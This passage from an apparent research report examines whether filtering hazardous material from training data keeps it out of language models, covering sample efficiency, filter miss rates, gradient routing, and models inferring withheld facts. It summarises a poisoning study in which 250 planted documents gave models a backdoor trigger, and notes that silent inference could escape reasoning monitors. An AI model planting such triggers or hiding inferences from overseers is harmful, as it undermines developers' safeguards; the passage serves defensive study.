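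Another way to get more from a fixed body of text is to have a model write variations on it. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues described in 2025, a program finds pairs of related documents in the corpus and a model learns to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents to add to the training data. In tests with models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, this gave as much as 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times more original text. If a developer used the method on a filtered corpus, the model would also write variations on whatever the filter had missed, so the developer would have to filter the new documents too.

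Records for training speed are weaker evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. They cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contestants can save time by using fewer tokens or by processing the same tokens faster, so an unknown part of this 33-fold gain in compute efficiency is a gain in sample efficiency.

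### Better data can look like better learning

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks laboratories have mainly widened and improved the data. For each new skill, they pay at least hundreds of specialists to write model answers, grading guides and explanations of their reasoning. The jobs can be as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the attempts that succeed. The model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice.

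Patel also points to how quickly rivals catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that models with open weights trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a leading model's output, but they cannot copy its developer's unpublished training methods that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those methods were behind most of the progress. This is suggestive at best, since competitors also publish methods, hire each other's staff and arrive at the same ideas independently. The cost of specialist data is stronger evidence that models still need many examples, since laboratories would hardly spend billions of dollars a year on examples if their models could learn from a few.

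One experiment tried to measure the contributions of better text and better training recipes separately. The experimenters took a published recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models mostly with multiple-choice questions. Over the whole period, better text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, which is only about 24 percent a year.

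These figures concern computation, so they don't translate directly into a saving in data. If the computation saved by better recipes were split evenly between smaller models and fewer tokens, a 3.7-fold gain would cut the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.9 over six years. At that rate, a 100-fold safety margin would last more than 40 years.

But small models may be a poor guide to a recipe's value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says many innovations help little or even do harm in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post about experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, likewise reports that the gains from new algorithms grew with computation. The experiment on recipes and text used at most 10^19 operations per run, about a millionth of what a large commercial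 run may use, so its 3.7-fold figure could be much too low for the largest models. Better text may also matter less for those models, since they have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

If Patel is right, data restrictions are more effective than the argument against them suggests. A model that needs hundreds of specialists to teach it office work is unlikely to learn something harder from a few stray documents. Better data would still help people who want to undo a restriction, though. An outsider could use the methods that laboratories use to select and rewrite text to turn many mediocre papers into a small fine-tuning dataset. The model would then need fewer tokens, even though it had not become more sample-efficient.

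### What falling loss shows

The leading laboratories publish little about how much text their models need. The closest thing to a public record is a set of loss figures that OpenAI released in a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company tested its base models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models.

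*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. In that fit, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A more sample-efficient procedure would produce a drop like this, but so would larger models, more or better text, or more code in the training data, since the test consists of code. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. It doesn't publish the number of parameters or tokens behind each point on the curve, so L is known in the Chinchilla formula but several other quantities are not.

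Total computation is not enough to determine how many examples a model was trained on. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. That is evidence of progress from something other than computing power. But 10^26 operations could be used to train a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 170 billion on 100 trillion, a tenfold difference in the number of examples.

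Even if the whole improvement came from better use of data, the equivalent increase in data would be uncertain, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. Suppose loss falls from 0.91 to 0.80 and the exponent b is 0.28. If the floor is 0.5, the fall is equivalent to about three times as much data. If the floor is 0.7, it is equivalent to about 14 times as much. Pachocki makes the general point that small gains matter more as loss approaches the floor.

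Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3.

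A direct test of sample efficiency would hold the text fixed. A laboratory could apply its training procedure from each of the past five years to the same 10 billion tokens, using models of the same size, and compare the losses. Training with an older procedure on increasing amounts of text would then show how many more tokens it needs to match each newer one. The most useful version for judging data restrictions would add a small, known quantity of text on one subject and measure what the models learn about it.

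### What the comparison with people proves

People learn from far less text than language models do. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 50,000 to 1 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million to 1 for one trained on 200 trillion.

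Some dispute whether this comparison is fair. One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a baby doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the results of pretraining, at 3 gigabytes against terabytes for a leading model. The genome is actually smaller than that, which strengthens the argument, since 3 billion base pairs at two bits each take up less than one gigabyte. Evolution could still have supplied the learning rule, the brain's general layout and the drives that direct a child's attention. Those are parts of a learning procedure, and engineers could in principle find equivalents for them.

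Another objection is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel allows that sight, sound and touch might raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would greatly narrow the gap with text models. However, people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that the volume of sensory data is not what makes human learning efficient. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words.

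Brain size might explain part of the gap. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse were equivalent to one parameter, the brain would be 20 times larger. By the Chinchilla formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about 4.5. Patel concludes that people learn by a method that scales differently from current models. The conclusion is reasonable but depends on applying a formula fitted to one kind of network to a very different one.

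The strongest objection is that people bring prior learning to a new task. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues found that much of people's speed at a simple video game came from such knowledge. People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders, monsters and keys were unrecognizable, people took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random.

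Some of the human advantage probably lies in the learning procedure rather than in prior learning, though nobody knows how much. Patel notes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors to teach them, while a pretrained model still seems to need a great many examples for each new skill. And nobody has built a general learning system that could learn to drive in 20 hours after the equivalent of 16 years of watching and exploring.

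For a data restriction, comparing an educated adult with a model that already knows most subjects is more relevant than comparing a baby with an untrained network. A model trained on everything except virology has still been trained on chemistry, statistics and the rest of biology. People with that background can learn a new specialism from a modest amount of reading. Suppose a science graduate becomes competent after reading 20 textbooks of 300,000 tokens each and 500 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 11 million tokens in total. That is close to the 10 million tokens that leaked through the filter with a 1 percent miss rate in the earlier example, so a model that learned as efficiently as the graduate would have a safety margin of about 1.

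The graduate would also have had teachers, exercises and a laboratory, so the reading alone would not have been enough. The human case shows that a few examples can suffice for a learner with rich prior knowledge, but not that such a learner can do without feedback or that filtered models are close to learning this way.

### Forecasts of a far more efficient learner

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) what would happen if AI automated research on AI software and progress sped up sharply as a result. It predicts that by the end of that process, AI would learn real-world jobs from as few examples as people do, or fewer.

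The forecast describes four routes to greater sample efficiency. AI researchers could find better algorithms for training from scratch, which human learning suggests are possible. They could also improve in-context learning, which is already far more sample-efficient than training, use a small amount of real data to generate a large amount of synthetic data, or search for an entirely new approach. Forethought is least sure of the first route, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has risen so far. It therefore nearly agrees with Patel about the historical record, but disagrees about whether the past is a good guide once machines do the research.

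Forethought also argues that a learning algorithm developed in one field usually works in others, even though a trained network does not. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used to process text and now also handles images and sound. If Forethought is right, a company could develop an efficient learning algorithm using only mathematics and programming, and that algorithm would also learn virology efficiently. Keeping virology out of the training data would not slow the algorithm's development.

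AlphaZero is a favourable example, however, because it could play as many games against itself as it needed and always found out who had won. A learner developed on tasks with instant, reliable feedback might be much less efficient in a field where an experiment takes a month and often fails for unrelated reasons. Forethought responds that companies can test new algorithms on many different digital tasks and some real-world ones, and keep only the algorithms that transfer. That would help, but moving from software to laboratory work is a bigger step than moving from one kind of software to another.

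Forethought expects AI to remain less sample-efficient than people when it first matches them at AI research, and to catch up only late in the acceleration that follows. Pachocki, in OpenAI's essay, thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, by analogy with the sudden success of OpenAI's models in mathematics. The essay does not say whether those advances would save data or only computation. If they saved data, the number of examples AI needs could fall abruptly. A developer who extrapolated from the slow gains of 2019 to 2025 might expect a safety margin to last decades, but lose it within one generation of models.

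## Withheld material that slips through the filter

In practice, every filter misses some of what it is meant to remove, and the French GPT-2 picked up, mentioned earlier, gives an idea of how much a language model can learn from the material that gets through. A sudden gain in sample efficiency would be less dangerous if filters let almost nothing through.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the training data for GPT-2, about 40 gigabytes of web text from which the researchers had removed pages in other languages. A language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a French phrase and then translated it. The researchers showed GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences, then gave it a new sentence to translate. GPT-2 scored 11.5 out of 100 from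 French into English and 5 from English into French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

This was basic French at best. The lower score is slightly below what you would get by swapping each word for its entry in a machine-made dictionary. The best system that had also learned without translated sentences scored 33.5 into English, but researchers building such systems commonly used about 500 times as much French. GPT-2 probably did better into English because it could already write English well and only had to recognise the French. The translations beside the quotations would have helped too. A leaked passage about a dangerous technique would likewise be most useful if it explained the technique in terms the model had already learned.

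### Why filters miss things

OpenAI's filter classified whole pages, so it kept French phrases that appeared in English pages. Filters for dangerous subjects have the same weakness. They can also make errors because of the labelled examples developers use to train the classifier, the classifier itself, or the threshold developers choose.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous domain. Labelling millions of tokens by hand was impractical, so they ran text through an existing language model and used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features. About 600 of these features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used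 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. It read the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to an infection or a computer program.

The 11 percent error rate given earlier is how often their best token classifier disagreed with these labels, counting both false alarms and misses. If the two were equally common in a sample that was half medical, the classifier missed about one medical token in nine. The labels were noisy, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

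Filtering whole documents is harder still, because medical text is scattered across the corpus. According to the token classifier, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore removes much harmless text and still leaves short medical passages in the documents it keeps.

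A filter also misses whatever the model reads before filtering begins. Rathi and Radford found that filtering from 40 percent of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. Removing material only from the later stages of training, as Moonshot did with its cyberattack data, is therefore likely to be much less effective.

### What each extra error costs

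To measure the harm from labelling errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Filtering became less effective as errors increased, with the steepest decline when errors were rare. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, since raising the miss rate from 1 to 2 percent doubles the amount of withheld material that gets through, while raising it from 40 to 41 percent adds only a fortieth.

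The experiment could not test very accurate filters, since it started from an error rate of 11 percent. Shilov and colleagues could, because they used simple children's stories in English and Spanish and knew the language of each one. They tried to keep a model from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. Even when the filter missed only a small share of them, the model became much better at predicting Spanish than one trained with a perfect filter.

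The experiment's random errors may exaggerate the harm from a given error rate, because a random flip can let through the central paragraph of a textbook, which a real classifier would rarely miss. But real errors can cluster. A classifier that fails to recognise an unusual notation or slang term could let through everything written about one topic, whereas one that misses 10 percent of a domain at random lets through only part of the material on each topic. The clustered errors would be worse for a dangerous task that depends on that topic.

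### Why filtering can look better on larger models

Despite the 11 percent error rate, filtering had a large effect, which grew with model size. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal produced the 7,000-fold compute slowdown described earlier, and document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller, with roughly 22 million parameters. The equivalent for document filtering is an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

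The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

These results are compatible with the harm from labelling errors because the two experiments make different comparisons. One compares better and worse filters on models of the same size, while the other uses one filter and compares each filtered model with an unfiltered model of equal size. A filter that lets more withheld material through is less effective at every size, but its effect can still grow with size as the unfiltered model improves faster than the filtered one.

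The way researchers calculate the slowdown also makes it grow. Suppose an unfiltered model's avoidable loss, R, falls in proportion to C^−α as computation C increases, and filtering always adds the same amount, Δ, to the loss on medical text. The slowdown is then:

(1 + Δ/R)^(1/α)

With α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the slowdown is 58-fold when R is 1 and 1,024-fold when R has fallen to 0.5. It rises only because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. The filter is no more effective at withholding knowledge, and the filtered model has improved by as much as the unfiltered one.

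In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found something close to this constant gap for document filtering. They repeated the medical experiment with their own models and measured how much filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Added loss, document filtering | Added loss, token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
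| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

For token filtering, the gap did widen with model size, though part of the last increase may come from a stricter filter, which removed 20 percent of tokens at the largest size and 15 percent at the others. The evidence that filtering becomes more effective with scale is therefore stronger for token filtering than for document filtering, at least among models this small.

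### Why larger models learn more from rare material

Filtering makes a common subject rare in the training data, so the danger from a leak depends on how well a model learns from few examples. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested this with eight models trained on the same Wikipedia text. They counted how often each of a large set of facts appeared in the text. For example, they counted any sentence that named both Boeing and the Boeing 747 as a statement that Boeing makes the aircraft. They then checked whether each model ranked the true statement above false alternatives.

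The larger models' advantage was mostly in rare facts. The study tested four network designs, each at roughly 200 million and roughly 400 million parameters. On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, average accuracy rose from 27.1 percent for the smaller versions to 30.2 percent for the larger ones. On more common facts, it rose only from 83.4 to 84.1 percent.

The researchers also fitted a curve for the probability that a model knows a fact it has met x times:

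P = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

A higher α means the model learns more from each appearance. Setting P to one half gives the number of appearances at which a model has an even chance of knowing a fact.

| Network design | Parameters | α | Appearances for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 0.084 | about 840 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 0.098 | about 320 |
| Llama | 208 million | 0.103 | about 240 |
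| Llama | 360 million | 0.120 | about 110 |

A fact that appears 24,000 times in a corpus would still appear 240 times after a filter with a 1 percent miss rate, enough to give the smaller Llama model an even chance of learning it. The miss rate would have to be less than half as high to keep the odds the same for the larger one. Design mattered even more than size. At about 208 million parameters, the newer Llama design needed less than a third as many appearances as the GPT-2 design. This is a gain in sample efficiency on the kind of material a leak contains, with the text and model size held nearly constant. But the models are tiny by current standards, and counting sentences that mention two names is a crude way to measure how often a fact appears.

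Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model learns a little from each example of a rare task, but training on common material overwrites the change before the next example arrives. In their account, a larger model has enough capacity to handle the common material well, so training on that material changes the model less, and what it learns from the rare examples accumulates.

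In the simplified mathematical version, the value of storing a pattern is its frequency multiplied by how much storing it reduces the error each time it appears. A network with room for N patterns keeps the N most valuable. Suppose a medical pattern appears in 1 percent of examples and storing it reduces the error by 8 units each time, so its value is 0.08. A filter that misses 1 percent of medical text lowers that value to 0.0008. A network that keeps only patterns worth more than 0.001 would not store it, but a larger network with a cut-off of 0.0005 would.

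Huang and colleagues tested the idea by adding invented tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to work out the hidden order of 100 arbitrary words from comparisons between pairs. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also solved pairs they had not seen in training. As the account predicts, the task was harder to learn when the same number of examples came in bursts separated by long gaps. The changes caused by ordinary text often overlapped with those the task required in a model with 20 million parameters, but there was almost no overlap in one with a billion.

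Huang and colleagues distinguish this overwriting from low sample efficiency. A less sample-efficient model would catch up with longer training, but a model that keeps overwriting what it has learned may never catch up. Overwriting would help explain the earlier finding that a larger model can learn facts that make up a smaller share of its training data. The researchers did not test extremely rare tasks or small models trained on far more text than usual, so it is unclear how rare leaked material must be before even the largest models lose it.

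### How far the comparison with poisoning goes

Shilov and colleagues use the poisoning experiment mentioned earlier to argue that filters must become more accurate as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. If the number of leaked documents needed to teach a capability is also constant, a developer who trains on 20 times as much text must cut the filter's miss rate to one-twentieth to keep the same protection.

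The threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents at every model size, so the experiment does not show that larger models need fewer examples. However, the researchers tested only three numbers of poisoned documents and could have missed a modest difference.

Teaching a whole domain also differs from what the experiment tested. All 250 documents taught the model to produce nonsense after one particular phrase, and nothing else in the corpus contradicted that lesson. Documents that slip through a virology filter would each teach something different. If a capability required 1,000 separate lessons and each needed 250 documents, the leak would have to contain 250,000 documents. The true number would be lower because real lessons overlap and support each other, but the experiment gives no way to estimate it. The comparison is closest for a capability that depends on one simple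 fact or trick, which many leaked documents might repeat.

### Anthropic's test on weapons knowledge

Most of these experiments used harmless substitutes, but Chen and colleagues filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized Anthropic model. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, give or take 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

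If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12 percent of the answers and the filtered one about 8 percent. Because the unfiltered model knew so little, the test is weak evidence of how much knowledge the same filter would leave in a much stronger model.

The remaining advantage could have several causes:

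- The classifier may have missed relevant documents.
- The permitted chemistry and biology may have been enough to answer some questions.
- The model may have ruled out implausible answers without knowing the right one.
- Anthropic reported this result for a threshold that did no significant harm to other abilities, so a stricter one might have removed more.

Chen and colleagues did not train models on known amounts of hazardous text, so their result cannot separate these causes. It would directly support the worry about leaks only if it came from documents the filter missed.

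The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The researchers had no labelled examples, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless documents and tested six kinds of classifier on them. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small model trained for the task, and in one version combined it with Sonnet. The combined filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge and slightly raised the test score. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer who used the miss rate from artificial documents in the margin formula could badly overestimate the protection.

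### Removing more than necessary

If a classifier is inaccurate, developers can lower its threshold and accept more false alarms, which harm larger models less, as explained earlier. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens.

A more sample-efficient model also learns more from the harmful text that the filter misses, but stricter filtering still helps as long as it shrinks that text faster than the permitted text. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the miss rate from 1 to 0.1 percent and also removes half of the harmless text. A model that is twice as sample-efficient could learn the harmless subjects as well as before. It would also learn twice as much from each harmful token that gets through, but there would be only a tenth as many, so the safety margin would still be five times larger. Lowering the threshold further stops helping when it mostly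 removes harmless text.

The harm from filtering is also uneven. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing the most medical documents, 20 percent of the corpus, slightly improved predictions of ordinary text but raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.44. Filtering the same share of individual tokens raised that loss by 1.01.

Shilov and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tried to keep biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. The model was better at biology when they removed only the articles classed as biology than when they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, the stricter filter also reduced the model's knowledge of those neighbouring subjects.

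### Confining the knowledge and deleting it

In ordinary training, every passage can change almost any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that restricts which weights each passage can change. The alternative to filtering that Shilov and colleagues proposed, introduced earlier, is a version of this method called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small part of the network for the withheld domain, and training works as follows:

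1. When a passage carries the label "withheld", the training software changes only the reserved weights.
2. When a passage carries the label "permitted", the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. When the label is uncertain, the whole network trains normally.
4. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

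Passages that the classifier misses fall mostly into the uncertain group, so they could change any weight. In practice, they mostly change the reserved weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something about a domain from labelled passages, they also help the model predict unlabelled passages from that domain. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn little. Shilov and colleagues confirmed that unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights.

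SGTM gave strong protection against missed labels in their experiment. In one run, they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model with 64 million parameters predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. That ratio stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when they varied the unlabelled share up to 40 percent, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With an ordinary filter, the model learns from everything the filter misses. In the margin formula, SGTM therefore made the effective leak 50 to 200 times smaller, enough to offset an equally large gain in sample efficiency.

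Cloud and colleagues found that absorption can extend beyond the labelled words. In a model with 700 million parameters, they confined what it learned from 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of the model. They then deleted that part, repaired the model with a little ordinary training and retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss on virology text, excluding those 20 terms, was still 0.171 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on general text was 0.032 higher.

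Cloud and colleagues found that ordinary filtering was more robust than this method when the labels were perfect, and their version of it weakened the model's other abilities in proportion to the amount of text they routed. When training on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The method does give the developer two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted users and a restricted one for everyone else. But anyone who stole the complete model would have all the withheld knowledge, most of which a filtered model never contains.

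Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that increases the model's error on the most clearly medical documents that the filter removed. This can weaken what the model learns from passages the filter missed, without anyone having to find them. In the largest model, suppression raised the added loss on medical answers from 1.27 to 4.09, while the added loss on biology answers rose only from 0.44 to 0.59. But a model with a high loss may still have the medical knowledge and have only learned to avoid correct answers.

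Neither method has been tested under hard conditions. The largest model trained with SGTM had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7 percent of its training text, probably a far larger share than a real dangerous domain would make up. With fewer labelled examples, the reserved weights might learn too little to absorb the passages that the classifier misses. Dangerous knowledge is also harder to separate from permitted knowledge than Spanish is from English, and a model may use the same weights for dangerous and permitted knowledge.

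## Working out withheld knowledge from related material

Even if a filter removed every document about a withheld domain, the remaining documents would still contain indirect evidence about it, because neighbouring subjects rest on the same principles. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous biological fact but keeps descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If a model could work out the fact by combining hints from many such descriptions, a filter that missed nothing might still not be enough.

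### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues tested this possibility with a harmless puzzle. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of the distance or direction between each of these places and other cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only cities at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby city could have revealed the answer, and added small random errors so that the model could not match a distance to one it had memorised. After training the model on 5,045 statements about each place, they asked it to identify City 50337 without any of the statements in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

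Across ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 percent of the time. Although it was trained only on distances and directions, it could also use the city it had inferred to answer a question about food. When asked which food was common in City 50337, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options.

The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model draws one conclusion from many separate observations, and out-of-context because the model sees those observations only during training. They tried four other tasks, with mixed results.

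| Training examples | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The definition of each function | Correct for most simple functions, weaker for more complex ones |
| Single flips of a biased coin | Whether the coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time | Low accuracy, but its stated probabilities revealed the right bias in 22 of 24 models |
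| Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80 percent probability on the right value |

The poor result with unnamed functions matters most for data restrictions. In the city puzzle, the label "City 50337" linked all the clues. Hints about a dangerous technique would be scattered across unrelated documents with no common label. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in safety-relevant cases, because those cases would require much more complex reasoning.

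However, GPT-4 was better at this than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training exercise itself, such as predicting the next coin flip, but it was better at answering questions about the hidden fact, so it learned more from the same evidence. The two models may differ in design as well as size, and the comparison doesn't show which caused the improvement.

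### How many hints a learner needs

A perfect reasoner could usually solve the city puzzle with three exact distances. The distance from Sydney places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney, a distance from a second city narrows this to two points at most, and a third usually settles which one. GPT-3.5 received more than 5,000 statements per city. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work, so the model may have needed far fewer, but a more sample-efficient learner clearly has a lot of room to improve on 5,000. A later model could therefore work out withheld knowledge from permitted text that contains too few hints for today's models.

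The coin puzzle leaves much less room for improvement. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 percent or 80 percent of the time. No learning procedure can do it with ten, because ten flips don't contain enough information. So the number of hints needed can fall a lot for some facts and hardly at all for others.

The city puzzle is also easier than a real case because GPT-3.5 had already learned what Paris was, where it lay and what people eat there. It lacked only the link between Paris and a meaningless name, so it had to choose from places it had already learned about. A model trained without virology would have to form concepts that appear nowhere in its training data. The arithmetic tasks are a little closer to a real case, because the models also learned unusual functions such as x + 883, which must have been rare in their earlier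 training data. But x + 883 is still a new combination of two familiar things, a number and addition.

Later work extends the finding to how models understand their own training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that a model can describe the behaviour its training examples teach it, and reports that models use facts from earlier training data to make sense of later examples. It also cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that later examples confirmed than from sources that later examples contradicted. If a developer planted false documents about a withheld domain to mislead a model, the model might therefore learn to discount them, provided the permitted text gave it a way to check them.

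### Combining facts learned separately

Real inferences usually take several steps. Suppose someone reads in one document that Anna Holt's husband is Peter Lind, and in another that Peter Lind grew up in Oslo. They can now answer the question "Where did Anna Holt's husband grow up?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires using one fact to look up another.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested four models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts that they had learned separately through fine-tuning. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to answer two-hop questions immediately. The probability they gave to the right answer also stayed at chance level throughout training. When they could write out the intermediate step, their accuracy was good.

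A likely explanation is that a language model produces each token by passing the text once through a fixed stack of layers. Within that pass, it has to find Peter Lind in the lower layers and then look up Oslo in the layers above. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research in which models often found the linking name but did not use it in the higher layers. If the model instead writes "Anna Holt's husband is Peter Lind", the name becomes part of the text, and the next pass can start from it.

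This seems to conflict with the city experiment, in which GPT-3.5 connected a meaningless name to a country's food without writing anything down. The results probably differ because GPT-3.5 had already learned about French food from thousands of pretraining documents and only the city's identity was new, while in the two-hop study both facts were new. If so, a model can readily connect one inferred fact about a withheld domain to what it already knows, but has trouble connecting two newly inferred facts without writing them down. A domain with many unfamiliar parts would then be much harder to reconstruct without writing out the steps than a single missing fact.

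*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes the gap between recalling facts and combining them as persistent, but notes that failures vary between subjects and settings. This gap does little to limit models that can reason at length before answering, as leading models now do, because they can write down one inference, build on it and continue for many steps.

Errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole chain is right only 35 percent of the time. But if the model can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the chain 90 percent of the time. Checking a step is easy in programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker gives an answer within seconds, but slow and expensive in biology, where it may take weeks of laboratory work. Withholding data should therefore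 be more effective against step-by-step reasoning in biology than in software.

Written reasoning is also easier to monitor. Treutlein and colleagues worry about silent inference because the knowledge appears neither in the training data nor in anything the model writes, where a human reviewer could find it. The experiments so far suggest that models make simple inferences silently but need to write out complex ones, so monitoring might catch an attempt to reconstruct a dangerous procedure but miss the inference of a single fact. If a company later trained a new model on the written reasoning, it would have to filter that too, or the new model would learn the conclusions directly.

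### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen date, withholding everything that happened or became known afterwards. In principle, such models allow an unusually clean test of inference, because historical records show what people later worked out and what evidence they used.

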